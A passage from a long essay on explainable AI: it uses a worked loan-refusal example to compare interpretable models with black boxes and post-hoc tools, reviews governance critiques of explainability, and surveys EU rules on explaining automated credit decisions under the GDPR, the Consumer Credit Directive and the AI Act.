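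A scorecard would suit the refused loan. If a missed payment is worth one point and high debt two, a small table could convert the possible totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into risks of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.80. The scorecard would reproduce all four predictions, while the rule reproduces only the decisions. If the lender lowered its cut-off to 0.25, the scorecard would still work, but the rule would have to change to "refuse anyone with high debt".

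Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, write the generalised additive model, the readable kind in Kaur and colleagues' study, as

$$f(x)=\sum_j b_j\,g_j(x_j)$$

where $g_j$ is the curve for input $j$ and $b_j$ is its weight. A reader can study one curve at a time, for instance to see risk fall with age and then level off. But a plain sum misses combinations, as LIME's did. If an additive model gave the correct risks for the three approved cases in the loan table, it would predict 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.40 for the applicant with both problems, and the lender would approve the loan. Many additive models add up log-odds instead of probabilities, which would give 0.49, also just below the cut-off. The builder can fix this with a term for the pair of problems, although every such term makes the model longer to read.

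None of these forms suits photographs, because using only seven pixels would not make a model readable. For images, Rudin's group built prototype networks. During training, the network selects parts of training images as typical examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble these examples and adds up the weighted similarities. Because the network calculates its answer from these matches, showing them to the user is not a post-hoc explanation. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes her group derived them from. But an ordinary network still calculates the similarities, so people can follow only the last part of the process. By Rudin and colleagues' own distinction, this makes the model partially interpretable.

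### The dispute over accuracy

DARPA's notional chart implied that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, which Rudin calls a myth. She asks whether it is fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network.

The belief that accurate models have to be complicated is older than DARPA's programme. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote of it in 2001 as an "Occam dilemma". In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that Breiman was comparing complicated models with simple ones that were too weak, namely linear models, and decision trees that the computers of the day could not optimise.

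Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac and Co., was one of the people who disagreed with Breiman at the time. He reported that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data, and that his large scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that the company's algorithm was an exception. In 2018 the company, by then called FICO, ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that black boxes and interpretable models performed equally well on the contest data.

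Rudin also argues that readable models can become more accurate, because people notice what is wrong with them. In her work on New York's power grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. But engineers who could read the models found errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions considerably. Her argument is plausible, although the cleaner data might have improved a black box as well.

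The evidence that readable models can predict credit risk and re-arrest without losing accuracy is fairly strong, though much of it comes from Rudin and her collaborators. It doesn't show that this is always possible. Rudin and colleagues accept that making a model very small almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat. They deny only a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which they define more broadly than small size.

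Rudin attributes the pattern to noise. Two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes, and even in the group with a risk of 0.80, one in five repays. The records don't contain enough information for a more complex model to do much better. A photograph of a chair, by contrast, always shows a chair, so a more powerful model can be more accurate. She accepts that this is why very complex networks dominate work on images and language.

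### The Rashomon set

Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

$$\hat R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

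where $\hat L(f)$ is the average error of model $f$ on the training data, $\hat f$ is the best model in the family $\mathcal F$, and $\theta$ is how much extra error the builder will accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole family that falls inside the set.

If the set of accurate models is large, it probably contains a simple one. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with a family of 100,000 models, of which 1% are accurate. A random selection of 526 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one accurate model. If 5% are accurate, a selection of 104 is enough. If the simple models in the family are like a random selection, there is a good chance that one of them is accurate.

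Readable models are not a random selection, and Semenova and colleagues say that the example is artificial. They also prove a more realistic version, which requires that every complicated model in the family has a simple one close to it and that small changes to a model change its error only slightly. Nobody can measure the size of the set on new data, but if several very different algorithms perform about equally well, the set may be large, and searching for a readable model is probably worthwhile.

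In the loan example, two yes-or-no facts define four kinds of applicant. A decision rule can refuse or approve each kind, so there are 16 possible rules. A refusal counts as a prediction of default. In the population where 10% of applicants have missed a payment and 90% have high debt, the best rule is "refuse if there is a missed payment and high debt", which is wrong 27.2% of the time. The second-best, "refuse if there is a missed payment", is wrong 27.8% of the time, and the third-best, which approves everyone, is wrong 32.6% of the time. If the lender accepts one extra percentage point of error, the Rashomon set contains the first two rules and the ratio is 2/16.

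One of those rules is simpler and almost as accurate, but the choice between them matters to applicants. Under the simpler rule, the lender refuses people who have missed a payment but don't have high debt, even though their risk is only 0.20. The refused applicant could also no longer get a loan by paying off the debt.

This is why other researchers see the Rashomon effect as a problem. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, treats it as "underspecification", meaning that accuracy alone doesn't determine which model the builder should use. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), which Rudin co-wrote, notes that if many models fit well, it is unclear which one people should interpret. In an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin describes the set as an opportunity, because experts can search it for a model that is also fair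 or relies on inputs they trust. Both views are reasonable, since a lender with several equally accurate models has more freedom to choose a good one but can't say that the data required it to refuse a particular applicant.

### When simple forms are hard to read

A list of 400 rules is readable, but nobody can keep it all in mind. Rudin answers that an applicant may need only one rule. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The lender can show a refused applicant the condition that applied, which is a true and sufficient reason for the refusal. This works for the applicant but not for a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats people in general, which is the difference between Lipton's two kinds of simulatability. Hoadley's scorecards raise a similar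 doubt because 27 inputs is far more than the seven or so items that Rudin says people can handle at once.

Even a short model can be hard to understand if its inputs are obscure. The rule "refuse if behavioural index 7 exceeds 0.62" is quick to apply but doesn't help an applicant understand the refusal. Rudin and colleagues assume in their advice on tabular data that each input is meaningful by itself. A lender that adopts the design definition therefore has to restrict the inputs as well as the form of the model, and check that the model's intended readers understand both.

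In the August 2026 interview, Rudin said that researchers "currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable" because they don't know what interpretability would mean for such models. She still held that noisy problems such as loan decisions and crime prediction don't need black boxes. Her position in 2026 is therefore narrower and easier to defend than the one the title of her 2018 paper might suggest.

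### Whether readable models help people catch mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what people gain from seeing inside a model. In four experiments, they asked 3,800 participants to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

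The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups of about 250. One group had no model. The other four saw either two or eight inputs to the model, with its weights either visible or hidden. The predictions were the same in all four, so any difference between them had to come from the presentation. For each of 12 apartments, participants in these four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

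People who could see the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow its good predictions more closely than people with the eight-input black box did, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. People who could see the weights were also worse at correcting the model's mistakes on the two odd apartments. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave similar results.

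Two further experiments suggest why. When participants estimated the price before seeing the model, those with visible weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The weights had probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

The participants were lay people paid a small fee to value apartments, so loan officers might behave differently. The results don't contradict Rudin's experience with the power grid, because the engineers there had time to study a model and its data, while these participants had to judge one case after another. But the results undermine the assumption that people will notice errors because a model is readable. Rudin and colleagues claim only that interpretable models let users decide whether to trust them, and may well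 lead users to distrust them.

### What a buyer can require

Rudin proposed two possible rules in 2018. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. A lender could write the weaker rule into a purchase contract without waiting for a law. The vendor would then have to test both kinds of model on the lender's past loans, which would show the lender how much accuracy, if any, it gains from the black box.

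A vendor selling a black box has little reason to try hard to build a readable alternative, so the contract should name up-to-date methods for building one or give the job to somebody else. A proof like the one CORELS produces helps by showing that a careless search didn't cause a poor result on the training data. But the proof covers only one family of models, and a different readable form might do better. The lender also has to decide in advance how small a difference counts as equal performance, which amounts to choosing $\theta$.

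Vendors may not want to sell interpretable models. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who thinks lawmakers could require such models where performance is equal, but that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. Publication matters to the applicant in any case, because even a one-page scorecard is a black box to outsiders if the lender keeps it secret. The lender should also test the model with its loan officers, including on unusual applications, because the apartment experiments show that a readable model can distract people from unusual cases.

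A black box with LIME or SHAP attached still doesn't meet the design definition of explainable AI, but the definition doesn't by itself forbid using such a system. Rudin accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, and where a person can check and correct the output, as when software outlines organs on a medical scan. In January 2026, she told Gulan (2026) that policymakers should require a compelling reason before allowing a black box for high-stakes decisions.

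Under that exception, a lender could have a language model search an applicant's bank statements for missed payments, have an employee check each one against the statement, and then use a published scorecard to make the decision. If the language model decided on the loan itself, nobody could check its answer in a similar way, because nobody would know for years whether the applicant would have repaid.

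## Explainable AI as an ethical and political effort, 2016 to 2025

A published scorecard would show the refused applicant exactly how the lender reached a risk of 0.80, but not why the lender refuses people above 0.50, whether the debt on file belongs to the applicant, or which employee can reverse the refusal. Shapley values also leave these questions unanswered. Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis argue more generally that readable models avoid some of the pitfalls of post-hoc explanation, but that explainability also involves many people and the whole life of a system.

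The governance definition is meant to cover these gaps. Most of the lawyers, sociologists and philosophers who supplied its arguments wrote about "opacity", "transparency" or "explicability" and had little interest in defining XAI.

### Where the word "movement" comes from

The wording of the governance definition goes back to Adadi and Berrada. They wrote that XAI had no generally accepted definition, and that the term tends to refer to a movement, initiatives and efforts responding to concerns about transparency and trust more than to a formal technical concept. Embarak's 2022 definition is nearly the same.

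The remark describes how loosely people used the term, not a political movement with members and demands, and most of the survey is a classification of techniques. Its idea of accountability also suits the organisation that runs the model. According to the summary in *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou, 2020), XAI supplies the results needed to audit algorithms and a provable way to defend their decisions as fair and ethical. A lender would welcome a way to defend its decisions, but an applicant who thinks a refusal was wrong needs a way to challenge it.

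Later authors mostly cite the survey on more technical matters. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) cites it for "strategies and processes" that make models more understandable, and *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management* lists it among surveys of technical approaches. The word "effort" can also have a purely technical meaning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): An Engineering Perspective* (2021) describes XAI as an effort to turn black-box models into "white-box" ones. Journalists use "movement" more freely. The business news site PYMNTS, for example, describes "the XAI movement" as gaining momentum.

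Researchers rarely define XAI as an ethical and political effort. Embarak's was the only such definition among the 15 from education research. In the definitions of XAI from the 100 papers that *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* surveys, "transparency" appears eight times and "trust" four times, but "accountability" is not among the recurring keywords. Neither sample represents the whole field, but they suggest that researchers more often treat accountability as a reason to want XAI than as part of its definition.

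### Secrecy, literacy and scale

The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, gave three reasons why people may be unable to see how an algorithm reached a decision about them. Each calls for a different remedy:

| Source of opacity | In the loan case | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate secrecy | The lender won't publish its model, to protect its business or stop applicants gaming it | Disclosure, or inspection by a trusted auditor |
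| Lack of technical literacy | The lender publishes the code, but the applicant can't read it | Education, or help from somebody who can |
| Scale and complexity | Specialists with full access still can't follow how hundreds of inputs combine | A simpler model, or explanation tools |

Only scale and complexity are properties of the model. Secrecy depends on the lender, and literacy on the reader.

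Burrell thought that complexity came from the way models are trained as well as from their size. Training adjusts a model to fit data, whether or not a person could follow the result. One of her examples is a spam filter that gives a separate weight to each word. A person recognises a scam email by its story, such as a stranger who needs help moving a fortune, and a list of weighted words doesn't resemble that way of reading.

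The methods and design definitions deal mainly with complexity, so they can lead a buyer to the wrong remedy when a model is opaque because it is secret. According to Rudin, COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. A vendor that attached SHAP to a secret scorecard would be offering an estimate of how the scorecard works when it could disclose the scorecard itself.

### Explicability, from AI4People to the EU guidelines

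In 2018 a group of experts called AI4People proposed ethical principles for AI in Europe (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018). The group compared 47 principles from six earlier documents and found that most fitted under four headings familiar from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. It added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

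They argued that the other principles depend on this one. People can't tell whether a system is doing good or harm unless they understand what it does, and they can't make it just unless somebody is accountable for the outcome. In the loan case, a readable model would provide intelligibility, but explicability would also require the lender to name somebody responsible for the refusal.

Policymakers were making similar demands. In Britain, the House of Lords committee on AI called intelligible systems a fundamental requirement for society to trust AI, according to *Unbox the black-box for the medical explainable AI*. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which included Floridi, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines kept explicability as one of four principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness.

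The group then turned its principles into seven practical requirements, which largely separated the two halves of explicability by putting explainability under transparency, and audits and redress under accountability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) notes that XAI could help with most of the seven requirements, but that people see it as helping mainly with transparency. A lender using the list could therefore assign explainability to its engineers and complaints to another department, and perhaps neither would tell applicants how to use the reasons for a decision in an appeal.

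The text of the guidelines is broader than the list. Under the guidelines, organisations should explain the human decisions around a system as well as its technical processes, and make available the design choices, the reason for using the system and how far it shapes decisions. Those human decisions would include the cut-off of 0.50, since a person chose it. Where a black box can't be explained, the suggested alternatives include keeping records that let auditors trace what happened. But the guidelines were voluntary, and binding duties came from separate laws.

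### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two problems that people tend to mix when they demand explanations. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for anyone to inspect. It is nonintuitive if people can read its rules but can't see why those rules should predict the outcome.

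Suppose the lender finds that people who fill in the application entirely in capital letters default more often, and the scorecard adds a point for it. The applicant could follow every step of the calculation and still not know why capital letters matter, or whether it is fair to count them. An inherently interpretable model solves the problem of inscrutability but may not solve the problem of nonintuitiveness.

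Selbst and Barocas argue that people often judge a rule by finding a story that connects it to the outcome. For example, counting missed payments seems reasonable because they suggest trouble managing money. This method is useful but unreliable, since a plausible story can make a bad rule look justified. A rule without one may still reflect a real pattern, and machine learning is used partly to find patterns that people would miss.

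They therefore ask for an account of how the builders made the model as well as how it works. The lender would record which outcome it chose to predict, which data and inputs it used, which alternatives it considered, and why it made these choices. A court or regulator could then assess the choices even when intuition can't help them judge the model's rules.

The cut-off shows what such a record can add. Suppose the lender earns $G$ when a borrower repays and loses $L$ when a borrower defaults. For an applicant with risk $p$, the expected profit is

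$$(1-p)\,G-p\,L$$

which is positive only if

$$p<\frac{G}{G+L}$$

A cut-off of 0.50 therefore makes commercial sense if a default costs the lender as much as a repaid loan earns. If a default costs three times as much, the break-even point falls to 0.25, and the lender would also refuse applicants with high debt but no missed payment, whose risk is 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.85, the lender would have approved the applicant, but that cut-off makes sense only if a repaid loan earns nearly six times what a default costs.

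The model contains neither $G$ nor $L$. SHAP can't assign any share to the cut-off, because it divides up the predicted risk, and the lender applies the cut-off afterwards. The lender may have calculated 0.50 from its accounts, or an engineer may have left the software's default in place. The only way to find out which is to check a record of the choice or ask the person who made it.

*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) distinguishes explanations by where they let people intervene. A "diagnostic-explanation" exposes a model's inner mechanisms, which helps an engineer repair them. A "role-explanation" justifies using the model by placing it in its social context. A justification of the cut-off would be a role-explanation.

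Because the lender writes the records, it could leave out an awkward alternative or invent a respectable reason later. A dated record made before the first refusal would be harder to alter, though someone outside the lender would still have to read it. The record also has to suit the problem. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) holds that explainability can't be separated from the harm it is meant to address, so a lender worried about discrimination would need to document different things from one worried about losses.

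### What the people around the model know

Even a complete record of the lender's choices wouldn't show that the applicant's debt belongs to somebody else. If the debt record is wrong, the right prediction is 0.20 and the lender should have approved the loan. SHAP would still attribute 0.25 to high debt in the half-and-half population, which accurately describes a prediction based on somebody else's debt.

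Employees may know about such errors when the model has no information about them. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) proposed "social transparency", which shows users how other people in the organisation have dealt with a system's earlier outputs. They interviewed 29 AI users and practitioners about an imaginary tool that recommends prices to a salesperson. The screen showed a technical explanation, along with who had done what with past recommendations, when, and why. A salesperson could learn that a colleague had rejected a price for a reason missing from the data.

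The interviews suggested that this could help people decide when to trust the AI and whom to ask about it. Participants also worried about privacy, too much information and copying their colleagues' biases. Because the tool was imaginary, the study shows what people expected to find useful but not whether it would have improved their decisions.

In the loan case, the officer might see a note saying that a colleague had overturned three refusals in March because a credit agency had merged the files of people with similar names. That would be a good reason to check this applicant's debt, and no explanation of the model could have supplied it. But the applicant couldn't see the note on the officer's screen.

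*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) mainly criticizes this kind of unequal access. It divides the people concerned into developers, operators (such as bankers), validators (such as auditors) and subjects (such as customers). Developers and validators tend to get tools and details of a model's internals, while subjects often get a vague reason. Citing earlier work, the paper states that people frequently receive enough information to comply with a decision but not enough to challenge it.

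Dhar and colleagues use the example of an imagined hospital that predicts whether patients with heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. A bar chart of SHAP values looks sensible because the clinician has little time and the hospital has little money, but this design does not consider the patient. The chart may also present earlier hospital stays as a neutral medical factor when they partly reflect poverty. Dhar and colleagues want designers to state such trade-offs openly, and they want explanations to show how responsibility is divided, how people can contest a decision and how the organisation will remedy harm.

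This is a fair criticism of treating the choice of explanation as a technical matter, but the proposed remedy doesn't go far enough. Designers would decide who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it, and the patient wouldn't necessarily have a say. A lender could follow the procedure conscientiously and still decide for the applicant that a bar chart was enough.

### Seeing without the power to act

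Suppose the lender does everything these authors ask, and its letter gives both counterfactuals, the reason for the cut-off, and the source of the debt record. If the applicant writes back that the debt belongs to somebody else, nobody at the lender has to read the reply.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, list this disconnection from power among ten limits of transparency. Disclosure can also hide important facts among unimportant ones, and it leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information by themselves. They recommend examining the people and institutions that make a system work, not only its code. Gerlings and colleagues report that Ananny and Crawford also deny that transparency necessarily builds trust, because trust depends on what an organisation discloses, when, and how accurate and relevant people think the information is.

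Their objection seriously weakens the idea that a good explanation by itself makes a lender accountable. It does less damage to the governance definition, which also asks for a way to challenge the decision. Applicants still need reasons when they appeal, because otherwise they would have to guess which record to dispute. Explanations also matter to the person hearing the appeal. Joshua Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, argues that XAI lets people justify what they do in morally important situations, which helps them take responsibility and keep meaningful control over AI. On this view, a loan officer who can't give a reason for the refusal can only pass on the machine's answer, though an officer who can give one would still need the authority to change that answer.

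A harsher version of the objection concerns the research field itself. In *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, published by the French data protection authority's research lab, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) suggest that XAI acts as a shield, absorbing criticism and outside demands so that the main work of building AI can continue. They don't accuse XAI researchers of intending this.

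Berkouk and colleagues draw their evidence from more than 16,000 publications. Nearly 60% of the 100 most-cited XAI authors had published nothing on deep learning before they took up XAI. Of the 100 most-cited authors in AI generally, only ten appeared in the XAI data, and only one had co-written any of the 100 most-cited XAI papers. Literature reviews made up at least five times as large a share of XAI publications as they did in comparable areas of computer science, which Berkouk and colleagues take as a sign that researchers keep surveying the field for outsiders without settling its foundations.

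These figures are fairly good evidence that the people who explain AI are different from those who build it. They are weaker evidence of a shield, because the same pattern could appear if outsiders had joined the field to hold AI developers to account. Berkouk and colleagues treat the shield as a hypothesis. A better test would be whether organisations that adopt explanation tools go on to change more decisions or only receive fewer complaints.

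### Objections to requiring explanations at all

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to explicability as a requirement for AI systems. He argues first that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on whether a person or a model makes it. Somebody refused a loan deserves a reason in either case, while many harmless uses of AI need no explanation. This argument fits easily with the governance definition, which already treats the decision as the thing to explain.

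The "catch", which is more troublesome, is that people can't judge whether an explanation is acceptable unless they know which considerations should count. If they already know that, Robbins argues, they could write the rules themselves and wouldn't need machine learning.

This overlooks the difference between knowing which facts are legitimate and knowing how much they matter. The lender may be sure that missed payments and high debt are fair grounds for refusal without knowing whether together they mean a risk of 0.40 or 0.80. Training on past loans can supply the number, and people can still check that the model uses only those facts. The catch is a stronger objection to rules such as the one about capital letters. A lender that accepted only reasons it could have defended in advance would have to discard that rule, however well it predicted.

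London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine should demand careful evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a particular use, and should not favour a less accurate system because people can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium for mood disorders without a settled explanation. Theories about why a treatment should work have often turned out to be incomplete or wrong. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* similarly observes that doctors and patients often want to know that a model is well tested and reliable, and may get nothing from its mathematical details.

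London's argument is strong where tests measure the result that everyone wants. A patient and doctor usually share an aim, but in lending, the lender wants to avoid losses and the applicant wants the money. The lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so most of its mistaken refusals don't show up in its data. It could approve a random sample of risky applicants to find out, but that would cost money.

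An accuracy test also cannot find the mistake in one person's file or determine who should be able to reverse a refusal. The lender should therefore publish its test results, as London's argument implies, and still give reasons for its decisions. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman reviews four papers which argue that explainability is not required for trust in algorithms or for other aims, and cautiously concludes that there is still room to think responsible AI needs it.

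### Whether so broad a term still distinguishes anything

If explainable AI includes records, audits, appeals and the conduct of loan officers, it may be little more than another name for responsible AI. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* comes close to that position by calling explainable AI the foundation of every part of responsible AI: fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety.

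The case for privacy is the weakest. The review cites work that combines XAI with privacy-preserving techniques, which shows that a system can have both, but not that privacy depends on explanation. The review also defines XAI in technical terms, so its broad claim is about what the tools are useful for, such as supporting accountability, and doesn't make those uses part of the definition.

Biecek and Samek (2024) argue in *Explain to Question not to Justify* that incompatible goals are slowing XAI research. They propose separating work on human values from work on examining and validating models, and consider the latter neglected. Under this division, vendors would at least have to state which kind of explainability they were selling.

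A narrower governance definition can count only measures that help somebody understand or challenge a particular automated decision. Encrypting applicants' files would be responsible but unrelated to explainability. Showing the applicant the debt record would count, as would recording who chose the cut-off and why.

A lender might correct mistakes promptly on appeal but never give reasons, or give excellent reasons but hear no appeals. Either practice would satisfy "understand or challenge", but explicability in the AI4People sense requires both reasons and appeals. A lender that wants to meet the stronger standard can't rely entirely on the vendor of its model. The vendor can document the model, but only the lender can justify the cut-off and give an employee the power to reverse a refusal.

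## What law and standards require to be explained, 2016 to 2026

Laws on automated decisions rarely use the term "explainable AI". They give people a right to information, reasons or a review, and mostly leave the choice of technique to the organisation that makes the decision. To see which definition a law is closest to, it helps to ask what the organisation must explain, to whom, and what that person can then do.

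### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A lender can still make such decisions if, for example, they are necessary for a contract, but the applicant must then be able to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only Recital 71, in the non-binding preamble, explicitly mentions a right to an explanation of the decision itself.

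Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman concluded in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017) that the law would create such a right. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. Explanation tools, the focus of the methods definition, produce roughly this kind of account.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2016), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disputed that the regulation created such a right. Lawmakers had removed the right to an explanation from the binding text during drafting. The rules on automated decisions covered only those based "solely" on automated processing, which left out many decisions in which a person played some part. Wachter and her colleagues read Article 15 as covering how a system works in general,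 which a lender could describe before it had decided anything.

Under the narrow reading, the lender could send every applicant the same letter, saying that it predicts default from repayment records and debts and refuses anyone who scores above 0.50. Under the wide reading, it would also have to say how it arrived at this applicant's score of 0.80.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles defended a version of the right in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They cared less about whether the law used the word "explanation" than about what "meaningful information" had to achieve. They argued that it had to be meaningful to the person who received it and at least let that person use their other rights, such as contesting the decision.

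Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to an explanation would help much in any case. They argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that people harmed by an algorithm usually want somebody to act rather than explain the decision.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy.

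When CK asked about the logic, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, even though the operator had refused her for poor credit. The agency claimed that trade secrecy protected everything else. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court. The court's expert thought she should receive the formula, the value it gave to each of her details, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check the answer.

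The EU judges held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it reached. The agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula alone or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must explain its model even if the model is complex. The judges also said that a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

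The court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that the information is mainly meant to let people express their view of the decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the standard as an explanation that lets the person "understand and challenge" the decision. This is close to the governance definition, although the judgment covers the explanation and not how well anyone handles the challenge.

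The judges did not adopt the expert's list, so someone in CK's position may still be unable to check an explanation herself. But if the national court confirmed that CK's favourable score did not match the refusal, the agency would have to explain how it reached the unfavourable result.

Trade secrecy can limit what she sees, but the agency can't decide that alone. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved. This is similar to Burrell's remedy for deliberate secrecy, inspection by a trusted outsider. Because this weighing must be done case by case, Austria's general exemption for trade secrets was incompatible with the GDPR. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

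An earlier judgment had weakened the objection about the word "solely". According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. An agency that sold the lender the figure of 0.80 could therefore owe the applicant an explanation even if a loan officer signed the refusal. Rijo adds that, under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a token human review doesn't take a decision outside Article 22.

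The rules may change again. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and lawmakers were still negotiating them when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Britain has replaced its version of Article 22 and, since February 2026, has allowed most automated decisions with significant effects, subject to safeguards, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records.

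### A separate right for borrowers

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, is more specific. Under Article 18(8), as SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes it, a consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing can ask the lender for:

- human intervention
- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
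- a chance to express their own view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision

Automated processing only has to be "involved", so a loan officer's part in the decision doesn't remove the right. This right comes closer to the governance definition than anything in the other laws, because the same organisation gives the applicant both the explanation and the means to use it. If the debt on file belongs to somebody else, the applicant can point this out and ask the lender to review the decision. But the lender doesn't have to reverse the refusal, and how seriously it takes a review will depend on national law and enforcement.

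### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry group Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Articles 13 and 86 both deal with understanding such systems, but they protect different people.

Article 13 requires the vendor to make the system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions with the information the lender needs to do so. The applicant can't demand anything under this article.

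Lawmakers considered requiring more. *Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024) compares the Commission's 2021 draft with amendments proposed in June 2023. The amendments would have required vendors and users to be able to "reasonably understand the system's functioning", and vendors to use all available technical means to make the output interpretable. That was a step towards the design definition, although those means could include post-hoc tools. The final text returned to wording close to the 2021 draft, so the lender has to be able to interpret the 0.80, but nobody has to be able to trace how the model calculated it.

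Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a high-risk system's output the right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. This applies even when a human makes the final decision, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a compliance guide from Agent Liability EU. In the loan case, the lender would probably have to say that a model predicted a risk of 0.80, that the lender refuses people above 0.50, that the missed payment and the high debt were the main facts against the applicant, and whether an officer could have overridden the result. The cut-off is relevant because the article covers the decision as well as the model. But the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so a borrower may often have to rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive instead.

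The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13 for credit models from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. It did not postpone Article 86. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the amendment, confirms that provisions lawmakers did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, which should include Article 86.

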